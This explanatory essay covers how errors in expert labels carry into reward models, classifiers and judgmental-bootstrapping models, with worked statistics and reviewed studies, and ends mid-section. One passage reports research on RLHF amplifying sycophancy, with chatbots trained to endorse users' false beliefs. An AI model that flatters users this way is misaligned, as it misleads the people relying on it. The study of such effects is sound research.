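# How errors spread when a learned model extends a small set of expert judgments

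## From a few expert labels to a model that judges everything

Many decisions call for expert judgment on more cases than experts can review. A common solution is to record experts' judgments on a sample of cases, train a statistical model on those judgments, and use the model to judge the rest. AI developers use this method to teach chatbots which answers people prefer and to build filters for dangerous requests, and researchers have used it to forecast which occupations will grow. A *label* is one expert's recorded judgment on one case, whether a class, a score or a choice between two answers.

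Some mistakes in the expert labels disappear once a model has learned from enough labels. Others carry over unchanged into every judgment the model makes, and the model adds a few that no expert made. What happens to a mistake depends largely on where it enters the process, so it helps to follow one example of the method from start to finish.

### One pipeline, start to finish

*The Future of Skills* (Bakhshi, Downing and colleagues, 2017) forecasts which occupations in the United States and Britain will be in demand in 2030. The researchers could not ask experts about every occupation, so they held workshops in Boston and London, with 12 or 13 experts at each, and asked each panel about thirty occupations.

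The researchers drew the first ten occupations at random for the experts to label. They chose the next two batches of ten by *active learning*, which uses the model to select what the experts label next. Here, they selected the occupations with the least certain predictions.

To label each occupation, the experts looked at two slides about it, with a plot of past employment, and marked whether its share of all jobs and the number of people in it would each rise, stay the same or fall. They also rated their certainty from 0 to 9. After half an hour of debate, they could change their answers.

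The researchers described each occupation by 120 scores for skills, abilities and knowledge from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and trained a classifier to predict the labels from these scores. Roughly, the classifier gives an occupation a forecast close to those of labelled occupations with similar scores. The researchers then applied the classifier to all the unlabelled occupations.

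From the model's output, Bakhshi and colleagues concluded that about a tenth of the workforce held jobs likely to grow and about a fifth held jobs likely to shrink. They drew lessons for educators and policymakers, although expert panels had never assessed most of the occupations behind those figures.

Systems that otherwise look quite different share the same stages: choose cases, collect labels, fit a model, apply it, and act on its output.

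A *reward model* learns from human judgments to score an AI system's answers, and its scores guide that system's training. The judges may be specialists or ordinary annotators, and their choices are the standard. They can supply just a small share of the labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people check a limited set of answer pairs under a strict protocol, and had language models label more pairs using the human-checked ones as examples. They then filtered tens of millions more with no human involved, and trained on 26 million pairs. In a test of one early round, human checking raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while labelling by language models without the human examples raised it by 0.1.

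Some classifiers learn from cases that a language model writes to fit experts' written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model produces questions and answers under each heading, and a classifier learns from these to score text for harmfulness. When an answer's score passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example of such rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Automated graders are built in a similar way. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, turned interviews with senior practitioners into written standards, had other experts label examples by those standards,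 and adjusted a language-model judge to reproduce the labels.

When a model extends expert forecasts from a few cases to many, as with the occupational forecast, nobody can check the experts' labels when they give them. The occupational outcomes won't be known until 2030, and a model that reproduced the panel's labels perfectly may then turn out to be wrong because the panel was.

### Turning choices into scores

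Reward models need a step that the occupational forecast does not. The labels are choices between two answers, but the model has to give each single answer a score. The usual bridge is the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after two statisticians who presented it in 1952. It sets the log-odds of a choice equal to the difference in scores:

ln( P(A over B) / P(B over A) ) = score of A − score of B

If 60% of judges choose answer A over answer B, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90% majority gives ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20. Training a reward model means finding scores whose gaps make the recorded choices most probable.

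Only the gaps between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted choice unchanged, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. Different kinds of disagreement can also produce the same gap. The gap between A and B is 0.41 whether 60 of 100 judges firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 waver and each would pick A six times in ten. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the types of annotator who made them.

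### What a label is made of

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire: as a measurement with error in it. Slightly adapted, their model reads

label = truth + shared error + personal leaning + random error

*Shared error* is a deviation from the truth that most of the experts make in the same direction on the same kind of case. Chew and colleagues use a broader category, item difficulty, which also includes hard cases where the labels scatter in no common direction. A *personal leaning* is a stable deviation particular to one expert. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator with little medical knowledge who marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false each time they are asked. *Random error* is the part that would change if the same expert judged the same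 case again. For example, someone tired or distracted may get an easy question about Venus wrong on one occasion and right on another.

In psychology, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made much the same division, splitting the error of professional judgment into bias and noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies their scheme to cancer doctors who outline tumours for radiotherapy. Noise includes both a doctor's consistent tendency to draw larger outlines than colleagues do and the random error that fatigue adds. If all the doctors miss the same edge of the tumour, that is bias, and comparing their outlines will not reveal it because the outlines match there.

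Mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. With a bias of 8 points and noise of 6, the sum is 64 + 36 = 100, so the typical error is 10 points. Halving the noise lowers it only to about 8.5, because the bias still contributes 64. Halving the bias lowers it to about 7.2.

Chew and colleagues analysed 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had each decided whether one sentence followed from the other. They counted a label as an error when it differed from the consensus. On a log-odds scale, the tendency to err varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74), less between annotators (0.30) and least between labelling occasions (0.22). The figure for annotators is a rough estimate because it is based on only four people. The method also misses any error that all four share, since the consensus contains it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models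 for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation error can distort later results even where accuracy and agreement are high.

### What the model adds

A model's *prior* is what it tends to predict before it has seen any expert labels, and some of it can survive training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt was to name, in one word, the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom", a difference that the shared labels cannot explain.

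The other error arises because the model cannot express some patterns of labels. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Such cycles occur when a different quality decides each comparison. To match the first two preferences, Bradley–Terry must score A 0.41 above B and B 0.41 above C. That puts A 0.81 above C and predicts that 69% of judges prefer A to C, but only 40% do. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is off by ten points each time. More labels would not reduce this error.

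This example uses invented numbers to show how the parts combine. Experts score cases from 0 to 100, and the true score for a certain kind of case is 60. The table compares one expert's label with the score that a model trained on many such labels gives a new case of the same kind.

| Part | One expert's label | Model's score | What tends to happen to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60 | 60 | The model recovers it as far as the labels and the description of the case allow. |
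| Shared error | +8 | +8 | The model copies it, however many labels there are. |
| Personal leaning | −3 | −1 | It partly cancels when many experts contribute, and stays when one expert supplies most labels. |
| Random error | +5 | 0 | It averages out as labels accumulate. |
| Model's prior | none | −4 | It fades where labels are plentiful and dominates where they are sparse. |
| Limited fit | none | +2 | It remains until someone changes the model. |
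| **Total** | **70** | **65** | |

The model is closer to the truth than the expert, even though it has two errors that the expert didn't make. Models can therefore be more accurate than the people who trained them, but with some other numbers the expert would be closer.

Good evidence supports the row on random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 simulated comparisons in which random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. The results followed the same trend as with clean labels, though slightly less closely, and the paper's theory predicts that the trend needs more comparisons to emerge when labels are noisy. The noise in this experiment was random by design, but real annotators' errors may not be.

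*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) argues mathematically that a bias shared by annotators remains in a reward model's scores even when the model has unlimited data and complete freedom to fit it. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a chatbot against a reward model.) The paper studies answers that endorse a user's false belief. If 60% of annotators choose an answer that endorses the mistake over one that corrects it, a reward model that fits perfectly scores the endorsement 0.41 higher. Training a chatbot hard against those scores can make the bias larger than it was in the labels, an effect known as amplification.

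### Labels, considered views and truth

So far "error" has meant distance from the truth. But a model's builders might instead want it to match the labels as recorded, or the views the experts would hold after reflection.

In a workshop like the one in London, twelve experts might look at a rising employment curve for a made-up occupation, and seven might mark "grow". Given a week, eight of the twelve would have settled on "no change", because they would have remembered that the curve rose when the statisticians reclassified some neighbouring jobs. A change in the law that nobody foresaw might then cut the occupation by a third by 2030. A model that matches the labels would predict growth, one that matches the experts' considered view would predict no change, and an accurate one would predict decline.

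The labels people record can differ from their considered views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever is in front of them. People may also interpret the same question differently without noticing. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In data on how harmful people find various prompts, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Purely random inconsistency should mostly have cancelled out, so the removed labels had some systematic lean. However, the less consistent annotators may also have held different views, in which case the filter removed opinions along with noise.

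The choice of target even changes whether errors seem to depend mostly on the item or on the annotator. Two months after labelling, the annotators in the sentence data reviewed the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, without being told whose were whose. Chew and colleagues then counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it now rejected it. Compared with using the consensus as the standard, this reduced the variation between items from 0.74 to 0.05 and raised the variation between annotators from 0.30 to 1.19.

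A model cannot always be trained to aim at the truth. Whether an occupation will grow or a claim about vitamin D is right does not depend on what annotators think, so their labels can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, for example, that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Whether a remark is offensive is harder to settle. Chew and colleagues allow each annotator a separate truth for such tasks, in which case an annotator's considered view may be the most that a model can aim at.

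Builders mostly measure how well a model matches the recorded labels, because those are what they have. The grader built by Goldfarb and colleagues judged the neutrality of AI answers about the news, and it reached an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Disagreements among the experts were settled by a procedure that ended, if necessary, in a majority vote. A model's *fidelity* is its agreement with what the experts themselves think, rather than with the truth. Measuring it requires going back to the experts and asking them about cases the model has already judged.

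## Random error, and why a model can be steadier than its expert

An expert who sees the same case twice may give two different answers, while a fitted equation gives the same answer both times. Psychologists have long studied a method that makes use of this difference, called *judgmental bootstrapping*. They fit a simple model to one person's past judgments and then use the model in that person's place. (The method is unrelated to the resampling technique that statisticians call the bootstrap.)

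*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace suggested using linear models to find out what corn judges had in mind. In an early test in 1961, Yntema and Torgerson trained people to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, shape and shade. After training, the trainees' estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values, where 1 would be perfect. A weighted sum fitted to the estimates correlated 0.89 with the true values, even though the experimenters had not used a weighted sum to set those values.

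### Goldberg's clinicians

The best-known study is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). He began with the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide and only occasionally learns what happened afterwards. The ratings contain random error, which can only make them less accurate.

To remove random error, researchers describe each case with a set of numbers, called cues, and record the expert's rating of it. A regression then finds the weights on the cues that best reproduce the ratings, and the weighted sum becomes the model. Rating errors caused by a bad afternoon are unrelated to the cues, so with enough cases they barely affect the weights.

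Goldberg meant the method for situations where nobody knows the outcomes, but he needed known outcomes to test it. He used data from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics, whom the staff had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had filled in the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a separate model to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses.

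On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their models' scores correlated 0.31. Of the models, 86% were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, 72% of the models were still more accurate.

A gain of 0.03 is small, though. A weighted sum of the scores reached 0.46 when its weights were fitted directly to the diagnoses, so removing the psychologists' inconsistency closed only about a sixth of the gap between their result and that one. Most of the gap came from the weights the psychologists gave the scores, which the models copied.

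Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling them. The mean of all 29 ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of that mean correlated 0.33. Averaging also cancels some of each person's leanings, which a model of one person keeps. The drawback is that all 29 people have to judge every case.

### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained when a model should do better than its expert with an equation that grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model". In this picture, the expert sees the outcome only through a set of cues. One regression predicts the outcome from the cues, and another predicts the expert's judgments from the same cues. The expert's accuracy, *r*, is then

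r = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

- **r** is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- **Re** is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the outcome is.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. Psychologists usually call it consistency.
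- **G** is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the expert weights the cues much as the world does.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert picks up something real that the weighted sum of cues misses.

The model of the expert applies the expert's weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is simply G · Re.

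Suppose G is 0.8, Re is 0.7 and Rs is 0.8. If C is 0, the expert's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.45, and the model's is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Now suppose C is 0.3, perhaps because the expert is a doctor who notices a patient's grey skin, and skin colour isn't one of the recorded cues. The second part of the equation adds 0.3 × 0.71 × 0.6, or about 0.13, which raises the doctor's accuracy to 0.58. The model's accuracy stays at 0.56 because it uses only the recorded cues. With these numbers, the doctor is more accurate than the model once C exceeds about 0.26.

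"Consistency" is therefore a slightly misleading name for Rs. A low value may mean that the expert is erratic, or that the expert is using good information in a way that a weighted sum can't represent. A linear model discards both the random variation and the useful judgment that it can't represent.

In Goldberg's figures for the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. Replacing the psychologist with the model gained about 0.07 by removing inconsistency and lost about 0.05 by discarding knowledge outside the weighted sum. For the average of all 29 psychologists, Rs and C were higher, at 0.89 and 0.13. Modelling the average would gain only about 0.04 and lose about 0.05, which is why it didn't help.

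### How often the model is more accurate

Two meta-analyses have since pooled studies that used this equation. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the outcomes, and the models' estimated accuracy was 0.64. The models' advantage was 0.11 over novices but only 0.01 over experts. C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so a linear model apparently leaves out more of the experts' useful judgment.

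These averages probably make the models look somewhat better than they are. Many laboratory studies did not report C, so Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero for those studies. They suspect this is why models seemed to help more in the laboratory than in the field. They also calculated the models' accuracy from the equation, and note that a real test requires new cases.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave people feedback during the task, because professionals rarely get it. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, the average gain was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts was −0.07 to 0.10, so these studies do not rule out a gain of zero for them.

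Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 of the 52 tasks as successes for the model, which seems generous. In their own list of results, the model beats the human judges in 35 tasks, loses in 11 and ties to two decimal places in six. The largest losses, of 0.14 to 0.19, came when clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests. Models also did worse than insurance managers at predicting which salesmen would succeed, and worse than polygraph examiners at judging who was lying. The difference was zero for weather forecasts.

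It is also unclear whether experts gain less than novices. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error in a smaller set of tasks, the average gain rose to 0.23, and experts gained more than novices (0.22 against 0.17). Only the weather study compared experts and novices on the same tasks.

One apparent failure of the method depended on how the cues were prepared. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and their models about 72%. Of the officers, 77% did better than their own model. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and refitted the models to the same judgments, 72% of the models did better than their officer.

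### Dawes's random weights

In 1971 Dawes explained bootstrapping much as Goldberg did, saying that the model extracts the sound principles an expert follows and leaves out the effects of headaches and boredom. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) retracted this explanation, writing "I was wrong." He had begun to wonder whether any linear model would do as well, even one whose weights did not come from an expert.

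To find out, he had an assistant build models with random weights. The assistant first scaled each cue so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome, then drew the size of each weight at random, and repeated this 10,000 times for each data set. The table gives the average correlations with the outcomes.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
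|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did better than the judges in four of the five tasks and matched them in the fifth. They also did better than the models of the judges in three of the tasks. Equal weights did better than the models of the judges in all five.

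This is because a weighted sum changes little when its weights change. Dawes gives an example with four unrelated cues, whose correct weights have sizes 2, 1, 2 and 1. Someone who swaps the sizes and uses 1, 2, 1 and 2 still produces scores that correlate 0.8 with the correct ones. When the cues rise and fall together, as test scores and grades tend to, the correlation is usually higher.

These results undermine the idea that bootstrapping works by capturing an expert's finely judged weights. They count less against the idea that it works by removing noise, because a formula with random weights is also perfectly consistent. In the lens model equation, any fixed formula has an Rs of 1, so formulas differ in G, which is usually fairly high as long as every weight has the right sign.

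The judges' models predicted outcomes less well than equal weights did. If random error had been the judges' only problem, their models should have predicted almost as well as weights fitted to outcomes. Part of the shortfall may come from noise in the estimated weights, since the Illinois judges rated only 90 students on ten cues. The rest must come from consistent errors in how the judges weighted the cues, which a model reproduces just as it reproduces their good judgment.

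Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for and much worse at combining what they find. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. Bootstrapping could not have made the overall ratings predictive, and in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list the model of these doctors scores 0.01 below the doctors. The useful knowledge was in the coded features, and weighting them correctly required data on survival.

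### When the labels are yes or no

When the label is a class, such as "harmful" or "harmless", a slip flips it. Let η be the true probability that a certain kind of case is positive, and suppose that experts flip a fraction ρ of all labels at random, whichever class the case belongs to. A recorded positive is either a real positive that the expert got right or a real negative that the expert got wrong:

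recorded rate = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η

When ρ is 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes a recorded rate of 0.74, 0.3 becomes 0.38, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. As long as ρ is below 0.5, the cases keep their order and stay on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off. With enough labels, a classifier trained on these noisy labels therefore makes the same yes-or-no decisions as one trained on clean labels.

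The noise still shrinks the differences between cases. At ρ = 0.2 they fall to 60% of their true size, so detecting a small difference takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels. The model's probabilities are also wrong, which matters to anyone who uses them as probabilities. In a reward model, the gaps between scores shrink proportionally more for strong preferences. Random flips at the same rate turn a 60% preference into 56%, which reduces the gap from 0.41 to 0.24, and a 90% preference into 74%, which reduces it from 2.20 to 1.05.

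Errors in one direction, by contrast, shift the classifier's cut-off. Suppose experts never raise a false alarm but miss 40% of harmful cases. If a case has probability η of being harmful, they label it harmful with probability 0.6η, which doesn't reach 0.5 until η is about 0.83. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will therefore pass a case with an 80% chance of being harmful, because experts would label such cases harmful only 48% of the time. Collecting more of these labels brings the classifier closer to the wrong cut-off.

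Each miss may be due to chance, since the same expert might catch the same case tomorrow. But chance errors average out to zero only if they are equally likely in both directions. Here, if someone knows the miss rate, they can correct for the misses simply by lowering the cut-off on the model's output from 0.5 to 0.3.

Checkers with this fault are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the programs and models that mark AI systems' answers during training. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, often because of formatting. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Language models used as checkers more often err by accepting wrong answers.

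Gupta and Joshi give a formula that covers both kinds of error. Written for probabilities, with ρ⁺ as the rate of false alarms and ρ⁻ as the rate of misses, it is

recorded rate = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)η

The cases keep their order if the two error rates add up to less than 1. A system that only ranks answers can therefore tolerate one-sided errors better than one that applies a fixed cut-off.

The formula assumes that experts are equally likely to err on every case of the same class, but real errors often cluster. Suppose experts miss 40% of subtle threats and 5% of blatant ones. A group of subtle cases, 80% of which are threats, then gets a recorded rate of 0.48, while a group of blatant-looking cases, 60% of which are threats, gets 0.57. The more dangerous group now ranks lower, and no single cut-off can correct the ranking.

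### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested and disputed how harmless noise is in the training of AI systems. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program compares each with an answer key, and training makes the matching answers more likely. The answer key takes the place of expert labels. Some researchers had reported that models learned almost as well when every answer in the key was wrong.

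In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined the "wrong" answers behind one such result. In a first sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checking software did not recognise the same answer written in a different form. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the data and retrained the model on problems whose answer keys were actually wrong.

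The model now scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on mathematics tests than one trained on correct keys. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. Methods designed to correct for noise did not help, even when Zhu and Kang gave one of them the true error rate.

Human mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries, and found that 372 needed correcting. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the uncorrected version than when trained on the corrected one.

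More reassuringly, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Rate or Fate?* that random errors in the checker slow learning without changing its final result, provided the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts both equally often, learning stops, and if it accepts wrong answers more often, the model gets worse. Their experiments with Python programming showed the same turning point. But the argument assumes that training continues for as long as necessary. In a comparison that Gupta and Joshi report from this work, models trained with a very noisy checker scored 14.6 to 16.0, against 20.8 with a clean one.

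Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for every answer to a problem at once. With up to 20% of results reversed, the model's score stayed within about one point of clean training, and at 30% within about two. These estimates are rough, and the true effect at 20% could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing results for individual answers instead, at a 10% error rate, lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though only two runs support that figure.

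The main difference from Zhu and Kang's study is that Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a problem marked wrongly on one pass was usually marked correctly on the next. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys stayed wrong on every pass. Those keys also came from the model being trained, so its answers easily matched them. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones, and training entrenched mistakes it already tended to make.

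Even mistakes of this kind don't always do much harm. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some correct answer keys with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, results with up to 30% of the keys wrong stayed close to those from training on correct keys. Alibaba's Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong keys in mathematics and science, which featured heavily in their earlier training. Meta's Llama models got worse at 50%, and they learned to match wrong keys almost as quickly as right ones.

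Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these findings by separating randomly flipped labels, which mostly slow learning, from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors, which lower its final accuracy. That seems right, but the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

A tired expert's mistake in labeling a case is random when it happens, but it becomes fixed once it is stored in the dataset. Training on the same labels again does not average it out. Only other labels can, either on the same case or on similar ones.

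### Why small label sets leave noise in the model

If one label is typically off by 10 points at random, the mean of four independent labels is off by about 5 points and the mean of 100 by about 1. A model also averages out random errors across cases, but it has to estimate all its weights from the same labels. In an ordinary regression, the share of the noise variance left in the fitted scores is, on average, the number of weights divided by the number of labelled cases. The share is usually somewhat higher for new cases.

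Goldberg's models each had 12 numbers to estimate, 11 weights and a constant. About 1% of the noise variance remains with 861 cases, and 36% remains with 33. Goldberg tested the effect of the number of cases on the 200 patients from the setting where the psychologists had been most accurate. When fitted to all 200 cases, every model did better than its psychologist. He then fitted the models to fewer cases and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. The share of models that did better than their psychologists was 97% with 66 cases, 86% with 50, and 62% with 33.

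Random noise in the labels leaves the relative sizes of the weights unchanged on average, as Dawes points out, but makes each estimate less certain. In a small sample, noise can by chance make a useless cue look important, and the model will then apply that mistake to every new case. Dawes puts the safe minimum at 15 to 20 cases per cue, below which equal weights tend to predict better than fitted ones. For Goldberg's 11 scores, that means 165 to 220 patients.

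Having more experts label the same cases only partly helps. In the workshops on the future of work, a dozen people labelled each occupation, which would cut the random error in the average label to less than a third of that in one person's label if their errors were independent. But each panel still labelled only about thirty occupations, and each occupation had 120 scores. A regression with 120 free weights could fit almost any thirty labels exactly, including their errors. Infinitely many sets of weights would fit equally well but give different predictions for the other occupations, so the choice among them depends on assumptions built into the model.

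## Errors that experts share and views that only some hold

Collecting more labels reduces random error but not shared error. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training fits the model to predict the experts' labels, whether or not the labels are true.
2. The features that the model receives also predict the shared error.
3. So the model that best predicts the labels reproduces the error along with the truth, and more labels bring the fitted model closer to it.

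Suppose experts grade written answers from 0 to 100 and give long answers 8 points more than they deserve. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average grade the experts give each kind of answer, which is 68 for a long answer that deserves 60. If the model predicted 60, it would do worse on new grades from the same experts, and further training would raise its prediction to 68.

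Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a version of this for reinforcement learning. They consider a system that learns from many scored attempts at a task, where the scores contain both random noise and a systematic bias. The expected squared error of each training step is

variance / K + bias²

where K is the number of attempts averaged together. The same formula applies to averaging labels. If single labels scatter by 12 points around an average that is 8 points too high, the typical error is 14.4 points with one label, 8.1 with a hundred and 8.0 with ten thousand.

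In Timor and colleagues' result, the bias term measures how the bias changes with the system's behaviour. A bonus of 8 points for every possible action would do no harm, because it would leave the differences between the actions' scores unchanged.

### When a shared error washes out

The second premise can fail. Suppose half of all answers are long, but the model receives neither the length of an answer nor anything related to it. It cannot give long answers extra points, so it spreads the error evenly and scores every answer 4 points too high. This does not affect a ranking of the answers, or a reward model, where only the gaps between scores matter. But it makes a grader with a fixed pass mark too lenient with every answer. The error vanishes completely only if it also averages out to zero across the cases that the model cannot tell apart.

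Hiding a feature from a model is difficult in practice. A language model that reads the whole answer has access to its length, and a model given only the number of paragraphs can still infer much about the length. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) links errors to discrimination when the feature that predicts them is membership of a social group.

Errors also cancel when experts err in opposite directions. A strict grader and a lenient one balance out if both label the same mix of cases. But if the strict grader labels all the medical answers, the model will learn that medical answers deserve lower scores.

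Some statistical methods are designed to correct for each expert's leaning. Chew and colleagues describe one from 1979 that estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. It can identify an annotator who is stricter than the rest, but it estimates the true labels largely from agreement among annotators. If nine annotators out of ten accept a confident but false answer, the method will tend to label the answer true and rate the tenth annotator as unreliable.

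Finally, a model may be too simple to express the error. Suppose experts overrate answers by 8 points only when they are both long and formal, and a quarter of answers are. A model that can only add one amount for length and another for formality cannot reproduce this pattern exactly. Its best fit looks like this:

| Kind of answer (a quarter of cases each) | Experts' error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
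| Short and informal | 0 | −2 |
| Long and informal | 0 | +2 |
| Short and formal | 0 | +2 |
| Long and formal | +8 | +6 |

The average squared error falls only from 16 to 12, and the model now misjudges three kinds of answer that the experts judged correctly. A simpler model may lose real patterns in the same way, so simplifying the model is a poor remedy unless the builder knows that the error is complicated and the truth is simple.

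A flexible model can instead conceal the error. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests an audit that looks for biased annotations by finding where a model's predictions differ from them. The audit underestimated severe bias because the model had learned the corrupted annotations, so its predictions matched them.

### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

To detect an error that real experts share, researchers need to compare the experts' labels with something else. For arthritic knees, they can ask patients how much pain they feel. Radiologists grade knee X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago with white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The cause might be outside the knee, such as stress, or it might be something inside the knee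 that the grades miss.

Researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 patients for training and development, and tested the network on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for radiologists' grades of the X-rays reduced this gap by about 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score instead reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

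The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grades left out. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the grades, and it explained 87% of the variation in them. A network that matches the grades so closely would, like the grades, leave most of the pain gap unexplained. The radiologists may have applied the scale perfectly, in which case the shared error came from the scale.

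The mix of patients mattered, as did the choice of label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

Reported pain is an imperfect label too, since it partly reflects stress and other things outside the knee. But an X-ray does not show stress, so that part of the label should mostly average out. The greater risk is that the network detects something like race or income from the image and predicts pain from that. When the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, the weight on the network's score in predicting pain fell only from 0.94 to 0.83, which suggests that most of its predictive power did not come from those factors.

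Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that the researchers attribute the pain gap to the knee without giving a causal explanation. Nobody knows which features of the X-ray the network uses. Grote and Keeling also speculate that the network may be less accurate for white patients. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, and the grades only 10%. Still, the comparison supports the copying argument, because training on a different label recovered information that a model trained to predict the grades would have been unlikely to learn.

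### Working conditions that raters share

A rater's tiredness or distress normally causes random error. But if many raters are tired or distressed for months, and this affects their choices in the same way, the errors do not average out.

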